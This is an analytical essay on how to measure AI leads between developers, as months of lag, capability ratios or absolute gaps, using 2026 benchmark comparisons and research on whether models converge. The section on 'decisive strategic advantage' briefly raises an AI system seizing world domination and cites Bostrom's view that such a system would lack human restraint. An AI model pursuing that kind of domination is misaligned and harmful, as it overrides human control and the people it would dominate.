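# Whether decisive advantage depends on capability ratios, absolute differences or time leads

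## What a lead is and what would make it decisive

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the distance between the most capable developer or state, the leader, and the next most capable, the follower. Some writers on AI policy think that a large enough lead would let one side dominate the world. It is hard to discuss how large the lead would have to be, partly because some people measure leads in months, others as a ratio of capabilities, and others as an absolute difference in capability.

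In spring 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was ahead of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and its lead can be measured in time, as a ratio or as an absolute difference. That April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with American models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so by this measure OpenAI was about eight months ahead. CAISI's scores also imply that GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best public model that spring, had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%, a difference of 34 percentage points.

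### Months, multiples and amounts

Let L(t) be the leader's capability at date t and F(t) the follower's. The time lead, or calendar lag, is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability, which is the τ for which L(t − τ) = F(t). The capability ratio is L(t) / F(t). The absolute gap is L(t) − F(t), in the units of the capability scale.

Measuring a time lead requires a dated record of the leader's past results on tests that the follower has also taken. The scale only has to rank the models correctly, because the measure depends only on when the leader first reached the follower's level. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the software developer yaroslavvb (2026) uses the simplest version, counting the time between the release of an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and the earliest date on which any proprietary model had scored as high. In June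 2026, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind by this measure, because GPT-5.4 had been the first to match its score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the 3.4-month figure doesn't measure how long Z.ai would need to climb from 51 to 60.

Measuring a lead in time has two other practical weaknesses. The dates are usually release dates, so if a company withholds a finished model for half a year, its lead is longer than the dates show. The measured lead also depends on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro was level with models only about two months old. CAISI's estimate of eight months deserves more weight because CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included some that no developer could have trained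 on, though it is an American agency judging a Chinese product.

A ratio makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, which CAISI's capability scale lacks. CAISI gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and V4 Pro a score of 800, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 is 1.6 times as capable. CAISI could add 1,000 points to every model and every task without changing any predictions, and the ratio would fall to about 1.3.

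Measuring an absolute gap requires a unit that means the same thing at the bottom of the scale as at the top, and test percentages are a poor choice. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and V4 Pro 90%. No model could have beaten V4 Pro by more than ten points on this test, so a six-point lead is larger than it sounds.

### Effective compute, logarithmic scales and Elo ratings

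Computation does have a true zero. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, and that DeepSeek used 4.2 × 10²⁴ to train V3.2, an earlier model than V4 Pro. The ratio is about 16 and the absolute gap about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. (Epoch marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative.)

A count of raw operations leaves out the quality of the algorithms. Effective compute includes it by multiplying physical computation by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a developer finds a method that reaches the same result with half the operations, and still uses 10²⁵ operations, its effective compute is 2 × 10²⁵ by the standard of the old method. If DeepSeek's methods were four times as efficient as OpenAI's (an invented figure), the sixteenfold lead in operations would be only a fourfold lead in effective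 compute. Outsiders have to estimate both factors, and efficiency is harder to estimate because companies keep their training methods secret.

Quantities like these span many powers of ten, so analysts usually plot them on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps represent equal multiples. The step from 10 to 100 is the same size as the step from 100 to 1,000. A difference on a logarithmic scale is therefore a ratio of the underlying quantities. This can mislead readers, because a gap that stays constant on the chart is a constant ratio, while the absolute difference may be growing very fast.

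Elo ratings, which come from chess, work in the same way. The difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. A difference of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of about 91%, and a difference of 200 points means odds of a little over 3 to 1.

CAISI uses the same scale but replaces the opposing player with a test task. Its statistical model assigns each AI model a capability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 400-point increase in capability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro are 460 points apart, so their odds of solving a given task differ by a factor of about 14 (10^(460/400)). Each score has an error margin of 28 points, so if the errors are independent, a factor from roughly 11 to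 18 is consistent with the scores.

So the same lead is an absolute gap of 460 in points and a ratio of 14 in odds. The gap in success rates depends on how often V4 Pro succeeds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. If V4 Pro succeeds 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61% of the time, a gap of 51 percentage points. If V4 Pro succeeds 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99% of the time, a gap of nine percentage points.

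The multiple of 14 comes from the fitted model, and the raw averages give smaller multiples. On GPQA-Diamond, the odds of a correct answer are 24 to 1 for one model and 9 to 1 for the other, a multiple of under 3. On a set of hard cybersecurity challenges, where GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%, the multiple is about 5. Averaging explains part of the discrepancy, because a benchmark mixes tasks that both models nearly always solve with tasks that neither can solve, which pulls the two averages together.

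### What "decisive" means

The standard term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for its holder to "achieve complete world domination" (as quoted in Mateusz's analysis of the case for an AI race, written at the research group Convergence Analysis). The holder might be a state, a company or an AI system.

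The definition concerns what the holder could do, whether or not they do it. Readers of KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argued over whether the United States had such an advantage in the first years of the atomic bomb and declined to use it. One commenter thought that the United States could have taken over the world by bombing Soviet cities, with new bombs arriving before the Soviet Union could recover. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, and would more likely have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports that Bostrom thinks this kind of restraint is a human trait. In his view, people hesitate to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, and many of the things that hold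 them back would not apply to an artificial system.

Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the period. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also suggests that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since a dominant power may have to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones.

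How much higher is disputed. Mateusz argues that being "merely much more powerful" is not enough, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, which by Mateusz's account all failed although the United States was stronger on every measure. An even more lopsided case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age tools and have driven off everyone who tried to make contact. The island is weak evidence, as Mateusz partly concedes, because outsiders have had little to gain there and have not tried very hard. The wars are better evidence, but they show only that the stronger side can fail to gain political control with the effort and losses it will accept. A commenter in KatjaGrace's thread offered Cortés and Pizarro as counterexamples, since each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others replied that epidemics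 and large numbers of local allies were responsible for much of their success.

Arguments about AI often replace this demanding idea with a weaker one, such as being first or being ahead. Being first means reaching a milestone before anyone else, however small the margin. The United States was first to build an atomic bomb, in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and the outcome was a standoff. Being ahead means doing better on a given test on a given date, and the order can reverse within a day. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the model beat the best American ones on one evaluator's front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). At the time, American policymakers were taking comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

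To claim that a developer can stay ahead is to predict future rates of progress. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known prediction, which is that once AI systems do most AI research, the developer with the best systems will improve them fastest. Any gap would then keep growing, and even a small early lead would become impossible to close. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper, finds it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive under those conditions.

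Even if that is right, it concerns only a lead in AI. The doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, also requires that the AI yield weapons or industry the rival cannot match, and that these be good enough to neutralise the rival cheaply. A company could stay one month ahead forever and never be able to dominate anybody. A lead that was about to vanish could, in principle, be decisive if its holder acted in time.

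### From capability to power

A lead becomes decisive only through some process that turns capability into power, and the right way to measure the lead depends on that process. In an old exchange in KatjaGrace's thread, participants disagreed less about how capable a team would be than about what it would have to beat. The exchange began with the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a ten-thousandfold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant, diegocaleiro, thought this too strong, because outcompeting a small and well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. The researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a ten-thousandfold increase would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

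There are three main candidates for the process:

- In a contest of strengths, the two sides' resources meet directly and the stronger side tends to win, so that what counts is the ratio or the difference between them, depending on the contest success function (the formula that turns strengths into chances of winning).
- In the crossing of a threshold, some absolute level of capability makes a new thing possible or blocks it, as when a modest nuclear arsenal deters a much larger one.
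- In the use of a window of time, the leader has something the follower lacks and must turn it into usable power before the follower arrives, so the time lead has to exceed the conversion time.

OpenAI's eight-month lead over DeepSeek is directly relevant if a decisive advantage depends on a window of time. If it depends on a contest between the two sides, the lead is informative only once someone estimates how much stronger eight months makes a side. If it depends on reaching a threshold, the lead matters only if that threshold lies between the two companies' capabilities.

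### Why the choice of measure matters in policy

Advocates of racing want to invest in a lead, so they need to know what would make it decisive. Mateusz breaks their case into four claims: that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, that it would be good for the United States to hold that advantage, that the country can get it soon enough to make the effort worthwhile, and that racing is still its best option once rivals react. We can't assess the third claim without some idea of how big the lead has to be, and in what.

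For those who want to slow down, the lead is the number of months they can do so without being overtaken. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the Chinese government's projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. Zilan Qian of the research institute GovAI asked people in Washington how many months of lead would be enough, and reports that none of them had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that their policies imply a larger lead is always better, which would mean that the time to slow down never comes.

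Export controls restrict chips, a quantity with a true zero, but people judge the controls by their effect on model performance, where the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In October 2026, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models just 3% behind their American rivals on the LiveBench test, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* presented this record-low gap as a reason to doubt that the controls work. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag might grow to nine months, partly because of tighter controls. The two reports used different benchmarks as well as different units. Tom's Hardware relied on the Artificial Analysis index, where the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47,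 which would be a 28% gap.

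## How one trajectory can show a widening, constant or narrowing lead

Suppose the follower repeats everything the leader does exactly τ months later, so that F(t) = L(t − τ). The time lead never changes, but the ratio and the absolute gap can grow, shrink or stay the same, depending on the shape of the leader's curve. Real followers don't copy the leader exactly, and the delay can change, but holding the delay fixed shows how much of an apparent change in a lead comes from the choice of measure.

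### A follower six months behind

If capability grows linearly, the leader's capability is L(t) = t, where t is the number of months since the start. With a time lead τ of six months, the follower's capability is t − 6. The absolute gap is always six, but the ratio, t / (t − 6), falls from 2 at month 12 to 1.11 at month 60. It falls because six units are a smaller share of 60 than of 12, even though the leader hasn't slowed down.

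If capability instead doubles every six months, L(t) = 2^(t/6), and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays at 2. The absolute gap is half the leader's capability, so it also doubles every six months.

Hyperbolic growth, L(t) = 1/(T − t), is faster still. L becomes infinite at date T, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With 24 months to go, the next three doublings take 12, six and three months. This is a simple model of a technology that speeds up its own development, because the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the level reached. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula can only describe the approach to T. A follower six months behind is at 1/(T − t + 6), so the ratio of leader to follower is 1 + 6/(T − t). It rises from 1.25 with 24 months to go to 2 with six months to go and 7 with one month to go.

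The time lead is six months in every row of this table:

| Growth | Date | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Month 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Linear | Month 24 | 24 | 18 | 1.33 | 6 |
| Linear | Month 60 | 60 | 54 | 1.11 | 6 |
| Exponential | Month 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponential | Month 24 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Exponential | Month 60 | 1,024 | 512 | 2 | 512 |
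| Hyperbolic | 24 months before T | 0.042 | 0.033 | 1.25 | 0.008 |
| Hyperbolic | 6 months before T | 0.167 | 0.083 | 2 | 0.083 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 month before T | 1 | 0.143 | 7 | 0.857 |

On all three curves, and on any other, the absolute gap widens when the leader is gaining more units per month than it was τ months ago, because the follower is now growing at the pace the leader had then. The ratio widens when the leader's percentage growth rate is higher than it was τ months ago.

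If a follower trails the leader by six months and both follow the capability curve L(t) = t², with t in months, the leader has 144 units to the follower's 36 at month 12, and 3,600 to 2,916 at month 60. Over that period, the lead widens in absolute terms (from 108 units to 684), narrows as a ratio (from 4 to 1.23) and stays constant in time (six months).

### Converting months into multiples

For exponential growth there is a fixed exchange rate between the time lead and the ratio. If capability doubles every d months, the ratio is 2^(t/d) divided by 2^((t − τ)/d), which simplifies to

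ratio = 2^(τ/d), or equally τ = d × log₂(ratio).

The exponent τ/d is the number of doublings that fit into the lead. When the doubling time is six months, a six-month lead is one doubling, or 2x. If the doubling time falls to three months, a six-month lead is two doublings, or 4x. In general, halving the doubling time squares the ratio that a given time lead produces. If the leader instead stays twice as capable as the follower, its lead shrinks from six months to three even though the ratio hasn't changed.

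When growth is slow, by contrast, a small ratio can correspond to a long time lead. *S-TIME-DISTANCE* (2018), a statistical paper on measuring disparities in years, gives the example of life expectancy in the European Union, where the difference between women and men was under 7% but women had reached the men's current level 26 years earlier. Both figures fit the formula because a 7% rise over 26 years is growth of only about a quarter of 1% a year. At that rate, doubling would take more than 250 years.

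A doubling time applies only to the quantity being measured. CAISI's figures for OpenAI and DeepSeek, an eight-month gap and a 14-fold difference in the odds of solving a task, imply that the leader's odds were doubling about every two months. They don't show how fast its computing power or revenue was doubling. On a logarithmic scale like CAISI's, steady exponential growth is a straight line, so a fixed time lead appears as a fixed number of points.

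### Scores with a ceiling

Test scores cannot exceed 100%, and this limit alone can make a constant lead look as if it is narrowing. Suppose the odds of passing a test task are proportional to capability, and the leader always has twice the follower's capability. When the leader's odds are 1 to 1, the follower's are 1 to 2, so the leader passes 50% of the tasks and the follower passes 33%. If both double their capability every six months, the leader's odds reach 99 to 1 about 40 months later. The follower's odds are then 49.5 to 1, and the scores are 99% and 98%. The gap has fallen from 17 percentage points to one, although the capability ratio is still 2 and the time lead is still six months.

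The gap in scores is also small at the beginning, when the leader passes 1% of the tasks and the follower half of 1%. If R is the ratio of the leader's odds to the follower's, the gap peaks at (√R − 1) / (√R + 1), when the leader's odds equal √R. For a ratio of 2, the peak is 17 points, with scores of 59% and 41%. For the 14-fold ratio between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro, it would be 58 points. On a test that starts out hard and becomes easy, the follower will therefore appear to fall behind and then catch up, even if the ratio never changes.

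A lead that looks small in pass rates can still be large in failure rates. If the leader passes 99% of tasks and the follower passes 98%, the follower fails twice as often. This hardly matters to someone who needs a few questions answered, but it matters a good deal to someone who runs a million tasks and has to repair every failure.

### The argument that models converge

A ceiling might be a flaw in the test, or it might reflect something real about AI. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it is real. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts on average. Loss falls as developers use more computation, but with diminishing returns, towards a floor that comes from the unpredictability of language itself. The three MIT researchers use the formula

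loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is effective compute and 1.7 is the floor. To halve the part of the loss above the floor, a developer needs almost 90 times as much effective compute.

"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" compares two developers who each begin with a training budget of $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The "meek" developer keeps spending $1,000 on each model, while the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2.8 for both developers, so the meek developer's effective compute grows about fourfold each year and its rival's 14-fold.

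The meek developer isn't a delayed copy, because it passes through the same levels at about half the speed and falls nearly six months further behind each year. With the paper's formula and growth rates, the measures come apart like this:

| Years from the start | Ratio of effective compute | Time lead | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.5 years | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 1.6 years | 0.20 |
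| 10 | 340,000 | 4.8 years | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 9.6 years | 0.01 |

The difference in loss peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks towards zero, while the other two measures grow without limit. The number of years to the peak is ln(ln(g_h g_a g_i) / ln(g_h g_a)) / (α ln g_i), where g_h, g_a and g_i are the growth factors for hardware, algorithms and spending, and α is the exponent, 0.155. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years.

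Loss isn't something that users care about directly, so the paper offers two ways to interpret the difference. The first imagines an ideal observer who knows what probability each model gave to every token, and who reads on until it is clear which model predicts better. The amount of text required is inversely proportional to the difference in loss. If the observer accepts a 5% risk of error, the formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak and about 220 after 20 years. The models do become harder to tell apart, but 220 tokens is only a long paragraph. (A real reader would need far more text, as the paper allows.)

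The second interpretation converts loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many school and university subjects. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to past results and found the pattern of a bounded score, in which the big spender's lead starts small, grows large, then shrinks as the scores converge. They also modelled tasks that require two or five correct answers in a row. The big spender kept its lead for longer on these tasks, but the lead peaked lower. The lower peak is partly an artefact, because no model in their data scored above 80%, so the fitted curve could not exceed 33% (0.8⁵) for five correct answers in a row.

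The paper's real-world evidence is mixed. Models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come close to the best models at any price, but being able to use a good model cheaply doesn't mean being able to train one. For training, the researchers had only parameter counts, and on that measure the difference between small and large models looked constant or growing.

The assumption that everyone gains equally from better algorithms has also weakened, partly through the same group's work. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 2.8-fold yearly improvement, had concluded that changes in the scaling exponent were negligible, which would mean that a better algorithm multiplies everyone's compute by about the same amount. But in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with old and new methods and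 found that the gain from one major change depended on the level of performance. Replacing an LSTM, an older type of network, with a transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a more demanding one. The other changes they tested reduced it by less than a factor of ten in total. Their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so the effect at today's scale is an extrapolation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests a less permanent explanation: developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were working towards it.

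If small developers gained nothing from new algorithms, convergence would be much slower. Under the original assumptions, the meek developer halves its excess loss every 3.3 years, but with cheaper hardware alone, each halving would take about 13 years. Its excess loss would then halve less than once in the next decade instead of about three times, which could decide whether a lead lasts that long.

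### Small gains over long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same diminishing returns and come to nearly the opposite conclusion. They consider a task made of many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The longest task it can complete with success rate s is therefore

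n = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the task can be about 693 steps long for the same chance of success. On a test of single steps, the second model would be 0.9 percentage points ahead.

The formula also shows where the two papers differ. In the next table, the follower makes twice as many errors per step as the leader, and both error rates fall tenfold from one row to the next.

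| Accuracy per step (leader, follower) | Success on a 100-step task | Longest task at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, 98% | 37%, 13% | 69 steps, 34 steps |
| 99.9%, 99.8% | 90%, 82% | 693 steps, 346 steps |
| 99.99%, 99.98% | 99%, 98% | 6,931 steps, 3,465 steps |

On the 100-step task, the gap narrows from 23 points to one. In the last column, the ratio stays at 2 while the absolute gap grows from about 35 steps to about 3,500. Gundlach and colleagues fix the number of steps and let the success rate rise, so even on their multi-step tasks it can't exceed 100%. Sinha and colleagues instead fix the success rate and let the task get longer, with no upper limit on its length. The disagreement is mostly about whether people will want higher success rates on tasks of a fixed length or the ability to complete longer tasks.

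To test whether length separates models, Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs almost no intelligence. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge.

The experiment tested two families of open models, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion). All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, the largest Qwen3, had less than an even chance of giving a correct total. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size didn't seem to diminish. The researchers chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

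The models did worse than the formula predicted because their accuracy dropped over successive turns. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to include wrong answers at a chosen rate. The more errors a model saw in its own past answers, the more new ones it made at turn 100. This also happened with larger models, but Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering stayed accurate even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

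In a final experiment, the researchers gave the models many words at once and measured the longest list each could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, the accuracy per step would be about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude. The two models would therefore score almost the same on a test of single additions, even though GPT-5 could sum lists five times as long.

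As the paper acknowledges, adding numbers is a poor proxy for running a project. Real tasks offer many possible actions and often more than one right plan. The scoring also gave no credit to a model that corrected its own mistake. In tasks where mistakes are easy to undo, small differences in accuracy should compound much less.

### Whether real tasks behave like chains of steps

The best evidence on longer and more realistic work comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. Unlike a success rate, which cannot exceed 100%, the time horizon has no upper limit.

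Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data fitted the independent-steps picture quite well, as though each model had a constant risk of failing during every minute that a human would need for the task. Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a curve that lets the risk change, and found that for every model the risk fell as the task went on. Ord accepted the correction in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A shape parameter of 1 on this curve would mean constant risk, and Ord gives values of about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for humans.

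If the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, a small lead on short tasks would matter even more on long ones, so falling risk doesn't support convergence. With constant risk, a model that fails a tenth as often on short tasks has a time horizon ten times as long. With falling risk, modelled by a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6, its horizon would be about 46 times as long. The exact multiple is very uncertain, though. Hamilton found that METR's original curve fits about as well as the Weibull curve, and Ord notes that the two give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

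### Which tasks each argument fits

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three from the convergence paper, puts both arguments in one framework. It examines how the performance gap between two developers changes when their effective compute, C, grows exponentially at different rates. If the performance measure has an upper limit, the gap eventually shrinks to zero because both developers approach that limit. If it has no upper limit, the gap vanishes only when performance grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extraordinarily slow. When performance rises with log C, for example, the leader's advantage keeps growing.

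They illustrate the choice with two software engineers. The first checks an AI system's code every few hours and wants the work in between to be correct. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually be good enough for this engineer. The second wants to hand over longer and longer projects at a tolerable error rate, and will keep preferring the most expensive model.

Fogelson and colleagues also plot both a widening and a narrowing lead from one trend. The leader's time horizon doubles every seven months, which was METR's original estimate. A follower with a fixed budget starts level with the leader at the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and moves along the same curve at 55% of the speed. Under their published formulas, the 50% horizon in 2027 is about 11 hours for the leader and 1.3 hours for the follower, and their success rates on one-hour tasks are 89% and 56%. By 2031 the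 horizons are about 1,300 hours and 18 hours, but the success rates are 99.8% and 92%. The follower is then much further behind in time horizon but has nearly caught up in success rate on one-hour tasks. Fogelson and colleagues call these curves stylised estimates rather than forecasts.

The theory of loss leaves much of the measured growth in time horizons unexplained. In Gundlach and colleagues' model, the leading developers' effective compute grows about fourfold in seven months, the time in which METR's horizon doubled. If steps were independent and errors fell only in line with the loss formula, doubling the horizon would take almost 90 times as much compute. Something besides better prediction of text probably caused much of the growth, and training models to reason before they answer is an obvious candidate, given how much it helped in the running-sum experiment. Gundlach and colleagues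 said they were unsure whether their model would hold for this kind of training, in which an AI can learn things that no human text contains. Their argument is stronger where the goal is to match a fixed body of human knowledge.

The convergence argument fits tasks of fixed difficulty where near-perfect performance is good enough, such as answering exam questions, translating a letter or beating a human at chess, while the compounding argument fits long, unsupervised work in which errors are hard to undo. Export controls on chips would therefore only delay a rival on fixed-difficulty tasks, as Fogelson and colleagues point out, but could hold it back permanently on long, unsupervised work.

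Direct competition is harder to classify, because the standard rises as the leader improves. Any cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so the most expensive chess program has little advantage left over the phone when each plays humans, though it may still have a large one when they play each other. If one program is always twice as strong as another on the scale behind Elo ratings, it wins two-thirds of their games (ignoring draws) however good both become, even when it beats every human 99% of the time and the other program does so 98% of the time.

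## What today's gaps between AI developers look like in each unit

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight models roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. Chinese and open-weight models largely overlap because most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. The broadest comparisons use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer results from the autumn.

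| Follower | Tests | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks (ECI) | 4 months | Epoch AI, May |
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | Many benchmarks (ECI) | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks | About 8 months | CAISI, May |
| GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks | About 6 months | CAISI, July |
| GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July |
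| Open-weight models | Photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September |
| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October |

The six-month figure for GLM-5.2 is the time since OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which CAISI judged about equally capable overall. The newest figure is nine months, which Tom's Hardware reported in November. It is a forecast that depends on American companies stopping Chinese developers from training on the American models' answers.

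Estimates differ on whether the lag is growing. On the ECI, it grew slightly, from an average of three months and about seven index points in Epoch AI's October 2025 report to four months and eight points in 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag had shrunk from its range of six to ten months during most of 2025.

Some of the spread comes from the rule for deciding that a follower has caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI compared that day's best open model with earlier leading closed models and found the last date on which the closed leader wasn't significantly better. Epoch tested significance by resampling the benchmark scores and refitting the index each time. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the resamples, which is a lenient test. When Epoch instead required the open model's score to be strictly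 higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

Developers also release models in jumps, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, so a follower's level often falls between two of the leader's releases. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI. It had passed GPT-5 (150.0), then over eight months old, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), then five months old, so its lag was somewhere between those two ages. At release, it was six points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to almost eight points, although the time lag had grown by only three days.

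### Points on the Epoch index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) sets out the statistical model behind the ECI. Like CAISI's model, it gives each AI model a capability, C, and sets it against a difficulty, D, here that of a whole benchmark. It also gives each benchmark a slope, a, which is how steeply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

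The ECI fits all the scores together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link them. Its scale is a convention, with GPT-5 set at 150, so a ratio of two ECI scores is no more meaningful than a ratio of two CAISI scores.

A difference between two scores does mean something. The formula makes the odds of a correct answer e^(a(C − D)), so adding points to C multiplies the odds, and a gap on the ECI behaves like the logarithm of a ratio. But the size of the ratio depends on the benchmark. On CAISI's scale, which has no separate slopes, 400 points always mean tenfold odds. Eight ECI points would roughly double the odds on a benchmark where each point adds 10% to them, and multiply them by about eight where each point adds 30%. (Both slopes are invented.)

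The ECI is also not a logarithm of raw computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek used only 27% more computation to train V3.2 than it had used for V3 a year earlier, yet V3.2 scored 13 points higher. OpenAI had used about five times as much for GPT-4 as DeepSeek did for V3.2, but GPT-4 scored about 20 points lower. If an ECI point corresponds to a multiple of any input, that input is effective compute, which accounts for better methods as well as raw computing power.

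Converting points into months requires knowing how fast the leader is gaining points. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. An earlier Epoch estimate was about 15 points a year since April 2024 and roughly eight before that. A five-point lead equals four months at 15 points a year and 7.5 months at eight. By this arithmetic, if a follower stayed five points behind while the leader sped up, its lag in months would have fallen by almost half.

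The eight-point gap between open and closed models in 2026 can reasonably be described as a lag of four, six, seven or eight and a half months. At 14 points a year, eight points is nearly seven months. The four-month figure is lower mostly because the generous matching rule shortens the lag in months without affecting the gap in points. Under the strict rule, the lag is six months. Epoch AI also compares the eight points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

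The scores are also uncertain. The error range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which is wider than the gap. The 90% interval for the average gap is narrower, from seven to 11 points, probably because errors in fitting the index tend to shift all the models' scores in the same direction.

### Scores on single tests

The lead can disappear on a nearly saturated test. When CAISI ran OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of 30 advanced high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, a difference of about a quarter of one problem. The prompt affected scores more than the choice of model did, since scores on the mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. On SMT 2025, another of these tests, GLM-5.2 scored higher than Mythos Preview, 97.8% to 95.0%.

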